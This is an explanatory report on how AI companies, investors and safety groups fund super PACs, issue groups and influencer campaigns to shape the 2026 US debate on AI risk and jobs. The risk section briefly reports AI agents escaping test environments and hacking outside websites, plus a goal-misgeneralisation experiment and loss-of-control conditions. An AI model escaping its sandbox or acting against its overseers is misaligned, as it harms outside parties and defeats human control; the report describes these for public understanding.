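# How industry advocacy shapes public debate on AI risk and jobs

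## The dispute over AI risk and jobs, and who takes part in it

Industry advocacy on artificial intelligence (AI) is the paid or organised effort of AI companies, their investors and the groups they fund to influence opinion, elections or law. Most of the documented cases are American, and many date from the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reports that political committees focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June 2026, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign spending. AI companies and their backers funded both sides of a dispute over how far government should regulate the technology. Much of that dispute is about two warnings, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that it could remove jobs faster than new ones appear.

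### The two warnings

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. Some writers define it more broadly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, includes any "widespread, severe and difficult-to-reverse consequences" that existing safeguards fail to contain.

The strongest short version of the warning is that companies are trying to build systems that plan and act on their own and outperform people at most intellectual work, but that they cannot yet reliably give such systems the aims they intend. On this view, a system with the wrong aims, the skill to evade its overseers and access to money, computers or infrastructure could do irreversible damage. People could also cause such damage deliberately, for instance by using a capable system to develop a biological weapon.

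*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, names three conditions for a loss of control. The system must have the necessary capabilities, it must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The harmful tendency requires no malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because training had given it the wrong goal even though it rewarded the right behaviour.

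Experts disagree about whether an outcome as extreme as extinction is plausible. Doubters argue that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives the doubters some support. It finds only "weak plausibility" for most components of a loss of control, but still recommends that governments keep monitoring them.

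Assessments of AI risk become outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. By September 2026, AI agents at leading companies had escaped their test environments and hacked into outside websites, according to an Associated Press story in Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026). These intrusions fall far short of a loss of control that nobody can reverse, but they reached real websites, whereas Bengio and colleagues had found the early signs of such behaviour mainly in laboratory settings.

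Earlier technologies such as the loom and the spreadsheet took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. People who warn about job losses argue that if AI can do most thinking work better and more cheaply than people, it can also do much of the new work that growth creates, and it may spread faster than people can retrain. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says AI may be a "more general economic substitute for human cognitive abilities" than any earlier technology, and a faster one. He sees a "decent possibility" of large and lasting job loss despite efforts to prevent it.

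The main reply draws on history. Bengio and colleagues point out that past automation caused severe hardship for displaced workers, but that strong growth in real wages followed for many workers in the longer term. Economists disagree about whether this pattern will repeat, mostly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable tasks more cheaply than people and whether enough new kinds of human work will appear. Speed also matters, because even if total employment recovers, a five-year transition is much harder on the people going through it than a forty-year one.

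The warnings about job losses and about losing control of AI both assume that AI will keep improving. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) observe in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the most optimistic promises about AI assume this too. Anyone who expects progress to stall therefore has a reason to discount both the warnings and the promises. AI could put many people out of work while doing exactly what its owners wish, whereas a loss of control requires AI that is very capable and does not do what they wish.

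### The camps

Companies and investors who want light regulation have the largest campaign organisation, a political group called Leading the Future. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China to overtake the United States in AI, and it argues for national standards in place of separate state ones. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has opposed a coordinated slowdown of AI development, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

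Amodei, who is outside this camp, states the case for restraint well. He concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, and that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Laws written too early can therefore impose useless paperwork and miss the real danger. He used to conclude that the law should only make companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. By June 2026 he thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules that would require outside testing and let the government block the release of a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

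Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that warns of AI's dangers while building the technology. It has also contributed $20 million to the Public First network, which opposes Leading the Future in elections. OpenAI is harder to place because its president helps fund the campaign for light regulation, yet the company itself came out for mandatory national safety requirements in September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development that same month.

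A safety advocate is a person or group arguing that advanced AI could cause very large harm and needs stronger safeguards or a slower pace. The definition applies regardless of employer or motive, so Amodei can count Anthropic among the safety advocates, as he does. But a firm that sells AI has a different stake from a campaigner who does not, and safety advocates who are independent of AI companies form a separate camp. It includes the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI, two nonprofits that campaign for AI safeguards, though they too have donors with views of their own. It also includes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He left the industry in September 2026, accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Opponents often call such people "doomers".

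Other critics dislike the industry and also distrust much of the talk of catastrophe. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that a company that says its product could destroy civilisation is advertising the product's power. They add that fear of hypothetical systems draws attention away from harms AI already causes, including strain on electricity and water supplies, exploitation of workers and invasive surveillance. Fear can also justify licensing rules that only the largest companies can afford. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, similarly complained to the Associated Press that talk of existential risk had crowded out discussion of present dangers, such as military AI systems that "are already used to kill people".

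These arguments are independent of one another. The advertising argument concerns who profits from a warning, not how likely the danger is. It also applies more to executives than to Coxon, who quit. Whether licensing rules would protect big firms depends on how legislators write them, as Luccioni and LaCroix themselves say. Testing the claim about distraction would require measuring where public attention goes. Shoker's example shows that a present danger exists, which few people dispute, but it does not show that talk of extinction keeps that danger off the agenda.

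Organised labour's conduct is some evidence against a simple trade-off. The AFL-CIO, an American federation of 63 unions representing nearly 15 million workers, launched a "Workers First Initiative on AI" on 15 October 2025, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). It is concerned about the number of jobs and also about employers' power over the people who keep them, including algorithmic production quotas, surveillance and the use of workers' data. Yet Lorena Gonzalez, who heads California's union federation, used the launch to call unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". By April 2026, the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, was saying that labour would make limits on AI a key issue in the midterms (Ryan, 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*).

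Unions and safety advocates have also signed the same documents. The signatories of the letter to Congress in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) include the AFL-CIO, Encode AI and, from May 2026, the Future of Life Institute. The signatories ask for protection from discrimination, privacy violations and economic insecurity at work. These are all present harms, so concern about the distant future did not keep these safety groups, at least, from working on current problems.

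### Advocacy, research, lobbying and framing

Advocates try to win people over to a conclusion they already hold, while researchers are supposed to start with a question and publish enough of their method for others to find the mistakes. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and their writing team had full discretion over the content, although Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the organisations that reviewed drafts. Amodei's essay is advocacy for particular laws, and Anthropic released it alongside a legislative proposal on testing AI models and a policy framework for job displacement, with a promise of substantial financial backing. Plenty of work falls between research and advocacy, such as Luccioni and LaCroix's academic paper, which has references and definitions but was also written to persuade.

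Lobbying means approaching lawmakers and officials directly. American companies have to report what they spend on it, but the public rarely learns what was said. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to a count by the nonprofit Issue One, cited by Michigan Public. Public advocacy produces advertisements, essays and speeches that outsiders can check. The two can overlap, since an advertisement shown to voters may be meant for the politician it names.

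Framing means choosing which aspect of a question to stress, so that the audience judges the question by that aspect. Estimates of AI exposure, which measure how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for, can be framed in different ways. Bengio and colleagues report an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed. A campaigner could turn the higher figure into "AI threatens six jobs in ten", while a software company could write "AI can help workers in six jobs in ten". The estimate doesn't fully support either claim, because it combines jobs in which AI could perform the tasks with jobs in which it could complement the person doing them, and it doesn't forecast how many jobs will disappear.

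Some framing is unavoidable because nobody can emphasize everything at once. Amodei complains that people in the industry treat public distrust as a sign that AI needs "better marketing", and he answers that people are worried because the risks are real. Both views frame the same distrust, and only evidence about the risks can show which fits better.

### Who makes an argument, and whether it is true

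A funded argument may still be correct. Payment affects which arguments get written, how often people hear them and which inconvenient facts writers leave out, but it does not change the facts. If a company pays an economist to show that a law would be costly, the payment does not change what the law would cost.

A speaker's interest in a claim weakens their word as evidence for it. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. If a company would make the claim whether or not it was true, hearing it from the company should leave the reader at 10%. If the company would be three times as likely to make the claim if it were true than if it were false, the reader should move up to 25%. The company's interest doesn't justify going below 10% in either case, because that would take evidence against the claim.

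Much of the dispute over AI companies' warnings concerns their motives. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading AI companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors, and that their calls for caution seemed meant to please investors ahead of stock market listings. If he is right, their executives would issue warnings whether or not the danger was real, so the warnings alone are weak evidence of it. The recorded intrusions into outside websites are stronger evidence because they do not depend on anyone's sincerity.

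Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) separates the question of whether to trust AI executives from the question of whether AI is dangerous. Evan Greer, who directs this digital rights group, says that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", and also that their technology is dangerous and needs strict regulation. These views are consistent only if there is better evidence of the danger than the billionaires' word, so Greer tells lawmakers to listen to independent experts, researchers and the communities that AI affects most.

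Three questions therefore apply to every claim in the dispute, including claims from the groups with less money: who paid for it, whether it is true, and whether it changed anyone's mind. The letter that the unions signed puts 2025 spending by the AI industry, venture capitalists and lobbyists at "hundreds of millions of dollars", all of it to press Congress for a law against state regulation, but gives no breakdown. Issue One counted $50.9 million for four of the largest companies, which covers their lobbying of Congress on every subject. The higher figure can be right only if it includes many more spenders or other kinds of spending.

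Heavy spending does not prove influence. Groups linked to OpenAI's investors and to Anthropic spent more than $15 million for and against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Shortly before the primary in June 2026, Michigan Public reported that the advertisements seemed mainly to have raised his profile. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, suggested that the spending was also aimed at other candidates, whom the winning side could threaten with the result. If so, assessing its influence means looking at its effect on politicians as well as voters.

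## The organisations, their money and their channels

In the United States, the type of organisation that buys a political message largely determines whether the public can find out who paid for it. Both sides of the AI dispute use super PACs and issue groups together, since each type has advantages the other lacks.

### Super PACs and issue groups

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Individuals, companies, unions and other committees can give to one (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports.

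An issue group is a nonprofit that campaigns on policy. The ones in this dispute are "social welfare" organisations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. They usually need not name their donors, so their funding is often called dark money. In exchange, they may not make supporting or opposing candidates their primary activity, which usually means they must spend less than half of their money on it, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

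The limit is fairly loose, because an advertisement can praise a politician without counting as political activity. Public First Action, an issue group that wants stronger AI safeguards, ran one that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him. The advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote, so it could pass as education about policy.

An issue group can also give money to a super PAC, which then reports the group as the donor, so the public record does not show where the group got the money. A super PAC's spending can be hard to trace as well. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to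 The Intercept's request for comment.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future was announced in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* that the group planned to help friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, beginning in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it earlier that year. That defeat gave investors an obvious reason to try to change the membership of Congress.

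Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm, gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Other supporters include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, the AI company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway. By early October 2026, Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation to the group after pressure from tech workers (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Gage still credited the couple with $25 million in November, so the withdrawn donation was presumably separate from the one Gage lists.

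Published totals for the group vary widely. In April 2026 it claimed $140 million in "contributions and commitments", a figure that included promises. Koltai, citing FEC filings, reports $125 million received and about $52 million paid out, which would leave $73 million. But Stan reports that the group finished the election with just over $20 million. That balance fits far better with receipts of about $75 million, the June figure that Michigan Public took from OpenSecrets' tally of filings. The June figure also matches the three gifts of $25 million. Transformer, an AI policy publication, had earlier described $125 million as the group's own claim, when the group's filings showed $50 million. For money received, $75 million is therefore the safer figure.

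Leading the Future passes most of its money to other committees, which buy the advertisements. Koltai found that it had given $20 million to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and another $20 million to American Mission, which targets Republicans. Leading the Future also sent $3 million to a state committee in Florida in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

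Build American AI, the network's issue group, promotes the industry's legislative agenda, above all federal regulation in place of state regulation. At its launch, it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. The law doesn't require the group to disclose its donors, who could be the people who fund the super PAC or companies that would rather not appear in FEC reports.

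### The crypto model and Targeted Victory

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large sum, using it to punish candidates who favour regulation the industry opposes, and spending on allies or potential allies in both parties. Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors. Politicians who have seen this happen to a colleague may avoid a fight with the industry, so a super PAC's money can have an effect before it is spent.

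The two campaigns also share people. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, is a spokesman for Fairshake. Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes several other links to the firm. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, was Targeted Victory's vice president of public affairs. Jill Barclay, Build American AI's legal president, was a managing director at the firm and had also been treasurer of an organisation that funded attacks on politicians sceptical of crypto. A fourth former executive lobbies on AI for Andreessen Horowitz. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Meta had hired Targeted Victory for a national campaign to turn the public against TikTok, a Chinese-owned rival.

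Consultants often move between clients, so these careers are not evidence of wrongdoing, but they help explain why the AI campaign resembles the crypto campaign even in its smaller tools. A Targeted Victory vice president ran Stand With Crypto, which scored candidates on their support for cryptocurrency. Build American AI sends candidates a questionnaire about AI policy and could use the answers to score them in the same way. Innovation Council Action, a separate issue group backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, has announced its own scorecard of lawmakers' support for President Trump's AI agenda.

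### Candidate advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai and the investigative outlet Bellingcat analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates. In Utah, Think Big promoted the Democrat Ben McAdams as having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's donors ultimately paid for both advertisements, neither of which mentioned AI.

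The safety side used the same technique. The super PACs attached to Public First Action promoted Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat, without mentioning AI, and sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on which voters they wanted to reach.

The Texas Tribune reported that by mid-March 2026, AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million to support at least seven Texas candidates for Congress. American Mission accounted for over three quarters of such spending in the state. It spent about $372,000 airing a single advertisement for Gober and paid for nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf in the primary. Its television advertisement for another Republican, Jessica Steinmann, came closest to the subject of AI, saying she would "promote and advance American innovation". Defending Our Values, one of the safety committees, spent almost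 $480,000 on De La Cruz. Meta's own committee put more than $1.2 million into Texas primaries for state offices.

The sponsors have a clear reason not to mention AI. Polls show that most voters are sceptical of it and don't want data centres in their communities, so a committee can help its candidate more by choosing a more popular theme. But someone who sees an advertisement from "American Mission" or "Jobs and Democracy" has no hint that AI money paid for it, and so cannot take the sponsor's interest into account.

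These advertisements are meant to influence Congress and add almost nothing to the public argument about AI. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the committees' strategy is "to elect kindred spirits", candidates who already agree with them. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice expects a wider effect, because legislators who received no money may also become afraid of angering the industry. Both could be right, since the spending could affect who wins seats as well as how everyone in Congress behaves afterwards.

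### Issue advertisements

Campaigns to improve AI's image predate the super PACs. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, launched a $25 million initiative called AI for America after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Its first advertisement, "What If", presented AI as a way to solve major problems. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, complained that too much of the conversation was about "hypotheticals of what could go wrong", and suggested discussing weather forecasting, cyber defence and early cancer detection instead. This framing draws attention to real uses of AI, but those uses aren't evidence of how likely the hypothetical dangers are.

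AI for America began with a six-figure purchase of broadcast, cable and digital advertising in the Washington market, where lawmakers and their staff would see it, then expanded to the rest of the country. TechNet named itself as the funder, so viewers could look up which industry had paid, but not how much each member company had contributed.

Build American AI was more combative than TechNet, which had promised to address AI's risks while promoting its benefits. Build American AI's organisers treated people who warned about AI as opponents to defeat. Moffatt and Vlasto said the group would "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups", and it appeared ready to target politicians who wanted states to regulate AI.

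Public First Action funds similar persuasion. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and other conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

### Paid influencers

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed that Build American AI was also paying people to promote its message on their own social media accounts. According to WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, a marketing agency called SM4 ran the campaign, and Lorenz learned of it because SM4 invited her to take part. Several other creators confirmed receiving similar invitations.

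In the first phase of the campaign, lifestyle influencers promoted the American AI industry. Melissa Strahle, who had 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted a video on 1 April in which she stood in front of an American flag, said that AI "lets me focus on what matters most", and called for investment in American-made AI. In the second phase, marketing agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. An SM4 staff member said the client wanted creators to say "why beating China is so important".

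Build American AI supplied creators with sample wording. In one script, the creator says she has "just learned" how hard China is trying to overtake the United States in AI, warns that China might obtain her children's personal data and take American jobs, and ends with "I'm Team USA!!!"

Strahle labelled her video as an advertisement but did not name the organisation that paid for it, so her followers could not know that this organisation belonged to a political network backed by AI investors. The sample script is harder to defend than the missing name, because it presents a paid line as something the speaker discovered by chance. That would mislead viewers even if every statement about China were correct. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports an academic's similar concern that viewers may think such content is independent.

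Josh Murphy, an ecologist with more than 130,000 followers, did not answer SM4's offer. He told WIRED that he was "not necessarily against AI" but that the mixture of general praise for the technology and hostility to China felt wrong to him.

Leading the Future did not deny the campaign. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, called it part of an "all-of-the-above communications strategy" and accused "dark money doomer groups" of spending millions on misinformation. The "dark money" part of that charge has a basis, since some safety groups do hide their donors, but Build American AI also hides its donors.

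Influencer videos are cheap compared with other spending in this dispute. American Mission spent enough airing one advertisement for Gober to buy about 74 influencer videos at $5,000 each.

### Supporter lists

In spring 2026, Build American AI announced that it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates", and it aimed for one million by Memorial Day in late May. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* reports that the group built the list through online petitions and digital outreach. The group said its supporters called congressional offices, signed petitions and wrote to Congress, but did not donate.

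A call from a constituent is a real political act, whoever suggested it. But the size of the list is a poor measure of how many people called, because signing an online petition takes a few seconds and a well-funded group can pay to show it to millions. The number would be more useful if the group published how many supporters had contacted Congress and how many had done so twice. The crypto industry set the precedent here as well when it claimed to have mobilised 52 million people in 2023. That is about one in five American adults, which is hard to believe as a count of activists.

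### Public First and Anthropic's conditions

Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action. It finances three super PACs: one for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values) and one for both (Public First PAC). The group's priorities include giving whistleblowers at AI companies legal protection and preserving states' power to regulate AI.

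An issue group, Public First Action, sits at the top of this network, whereas Leading the Future is itself a super PAC. Koltai found that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC, but outsiders cannot tell whose money it was. The network therefore discloses less about the sources of its election funds than Leading the Future does, although it campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

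Much of Public First Action's funding comes from undisclosed sources. By 30 June 2026 the group said it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic, the only large donor to have come forward, had given $20 million by then, so more than $60 million had come from other sources.

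Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its $20 million gift to influence federal elections. But when the company announced the gift in February 2026, news organisations took it for campaign money, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Transformer reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after the publication asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected the mistake. Transformer argues that the mistake helped Public First by making it look like a match for Leading the Future and better able to attract other donors.

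When it announced a second $20 million gift in July, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", whether federal, state or local. Anthropic used the same announcement to promote its own proposal for AI legislation. The gifts are therefore industry advocacy in the same sense as the money behind Build American AI, although Anthropic put its name to them.

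The condition keeps Anthropic's own dollars out of campaigns, but how much it restrains Public First Action is less clear. The group can use the gifts for education and shift money it would have spent on education to elections. Education spending also raises the limit on election work, which must take up less than half of an issue group's spending. Spending $40 million on education would therefore allow the group to spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections.

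Anthropic's staff face no such restriction when they give their own money. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together contributed more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Some OpenAI employees were therefore funding a different network from the one their company's president was funding.

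### The Guardrails Alliance

The Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that began in June 2026 with money from tech workers, unions and parents. Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, founded it to support AI regulation and workers' rights and to counter the political spending of AI billionaires. It had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). But its filing showed nearly $400,000 in cash at the end of June, less than two weeks later. Some of the $5 million may have been pledged but not yet paid, or the group may have spent quickly on the New York primary that month.

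Its first advertisements for the general election, announced in October, cost $1.2 million. They attacked two Republicans and one Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported.

### The sums compared

Safety groups often present themselves as the poorer side, and they did raise less for super PACs, but they and their populist allies appear to have outspent the industry side on the 2026 elections. Using Transformer's tracker of FEC reports, Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the safety side and its populist allies. The industry figure may be too low. Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million by June, according to Michigan Public, and Stan reports about $10 million more for the general election, for a total of roughly $33.5 million. That is still less than the other side's $44.4 million,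 though that figure covers several committees besides Public First's.

Other published totals measure different things. Stan cites Molly White's count of $79 million across 68 seats. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) reports $250 million, but that includes crypto super PACs, which evidently spent more than the AI ones. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leading figures gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. That total covers donors on both sides, including Anthropic, and counts gifts whether or not the recipients spent them. The Center campaigns for limits on political money, so it has a reason to stress the largest sum.

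The figures below don't cover all spending on persuasion, because issue groups don't have to report most of their advertising, influencer fees or petition drives. They also predate the super PACs' post-election reports, which were due on 3 December 2026.

| Group | Known funders | Pledged, planned or claimed | Raised | Spent or passed on | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (super PAC), with Think Big and American Mission | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm; Greg and Anna Brockman | More than $140m, with affiliates (Axios) | About $75m by June 2026 (Michigan Public); $125m according to Koltai | About $52m, including $40m to its two arms (Koltai) | Light regulation under one national standard |
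| Build American AI (issue group) | Not disclosed | At least $10m of advertising (Axios) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Federal rules in place of state ones |
| Public First Action (issue group), with three super PACs | Anthropic, $40m, not for elections (Anthropic); AI company staff; others not disclosed | $15m project for conservatives (Baeza Garcia) | More than $80m by June 2026, by its own count (Axios) | $24.3m to its super PACs (Koltai) | Stronger safeguards; states keep their power to regulate |
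| Guardrails Alliance (super PAC) | Tech workers, unions, parents | Target of $15m (Constantin); $1.2m of advertising (Curi) | About $5m reported at launch (Constantin) | No total published at launch | Strong AI rules and workers' rights |
| AI for America (trade association campaign) | TechNet | $25m (TechNet) | Not applicable | Six-figure first campaign (TechNet) | Public support for AI's benefits |

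## How safety advocates are described

In May 2026 a spokesman for Leading the Future told WIRED that "dark money doomer groups" were spreading misinformation about AI. The phrase combines two older accusations, that people who warn about AI are irrational and that rich backers pay them to do it. Marc Andreessen made both in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay he published in June 2023 on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. The firm became one of Leading the Future's main funders two years later.

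### The 2023 essay

Andreessen wrote the essay because what he called a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen*. He spends much of the essay praising the technology. Andreessen (2023) also disputes particular risks, including extinction and mass unemployment, and explains why so many people are afraid. He calls their fear a "moral panic", a social contagion that can inflate a legitimate concern into hysteria.

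He offers three explanations for the warnings about extinction. He says that people who build AI and warn about it are boasting, because confessing to a terrible invention is a way of claiming credit for an important one. He also says that professional safety researchers say what they are paid to say, and that the most extreme advocates have joined a cult. A reader could use these explanations to dismiss an engineer, a researcher or a volunteer without listening to their arguments. Someone could also give the same explanations whether or not AI was dangerous, so they don't help to decide whether it is.

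Andreessen writes that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and he goes on to address the arguments. He then returns to motives. He says he would not normally do this, but he finds the extinction warnings so extreme and unscientific that he makes an exception.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from them because the laws closed the legal shops for a day.

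Andreessen uses Prohibition to illustrate a pattern that he also sees in AI. Sincere believers create a demand for regulation, he argues, and companies that would profit from less competition join them. The companies are better at politics, so they shape the rules, and the result is regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry it is meant to control. As evidence, he cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers presented as a remedy for banks that were "too big to fail", and says the same banks are now much larger.

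The banking example is weaker than it looks, because several of the largest banks grew by taking over failing rivals in 2008, before the law existed, and growth after a law passes isn't necessarily caused by it. The general theory is more useful, since businesses do seek rules that hurt their competitors. But it predicts who will try to shape a law, not whether the danger behind the law is real. Andreessen himself says the pattern holds "even when the Baptists are right". The theory is therefore a reason to read proposed rules closely, but it doesn't justify ignoring the warning.

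Who benefits from regulation depends on the rule. A licence that every developer had to buy would suit large companies, which can spread the cost over more sales. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets transparency rules and protects whistleblowers at large AI companies, so it does little to keep small competitors out. OpenAI did not act as if it expected the law to protect it. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, says OpenAI asked the governor to exempt any company that does evaluation work with the federal government. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says it did not oppose the bill and only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards".

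Mandatory testing before release, which Anthropic's chief executive favours, is a harder case. It would give Anthropic an advantage over small rivals, which could less easily afford the tests, but it would also let the government block Anthropic's own products.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Albergotti judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking", but that is only a reporter's impression. Calling something a "strategy" is a claim about intent, and Anthropic's possible gain from a rule cannot establish intent. Internal documents could, as could a proposal with thresholds that caught Anthropic's rivals and spared Anthropic.

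Andreessen writes that a researcher who is paid a salary is probably a bootlegger, and the same argument applies to investors, whose stakes are much larger. Testing delays products and liability makes them more expensive, so a fund that owns shares in AI companies can profit from the absence of rules. Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from venture capital, according to Axios. Andreessen ends his essay by saying he and his firm are "thrilled to back" AI engineers.

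Andreessen's defenders could answer that a bootlegger wants the law to restrict other people, whereas an investor who opposes regulation only wants to be left alone. That distinction is fair if the product harms only its buyers, but if it can harm others, the investor profits from a risk that other people bear. Investors who oppose regulation also have their own Baptists, who sincerely believe that developing AI is what Andreessen calls a "moral obligation".

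### "Doomer"

Before the AI dispute, people used "doomer" for those who expected oil shortages or climate change to end industrial civilisation. Taken literally, it describes someone who thinks catastrophe is likely. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can), says even AI developers put the chance of extinction at a few per cent. Someone who believes the chance is 3% expects humanity to survive, and wants precautions for the same reason that people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

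Others think that disaster is probable unless development stops, and for them the word is accurate, though rude. It describes Anthropic poorly, since the company's announcement of its first gift to Public First Action opens with the "enormous benefits" that AI will bring before turning to the risks (Anthropic, 2026).

In 2023, Andreessen was already using "doomer" loosely, applying it to people who feared extinction, people who worried about hate speech and misinformation, and "automation-kills-jobs doomers". The last group had made a forecast about the labour market, which a person can accept without believing that machines will kill people.

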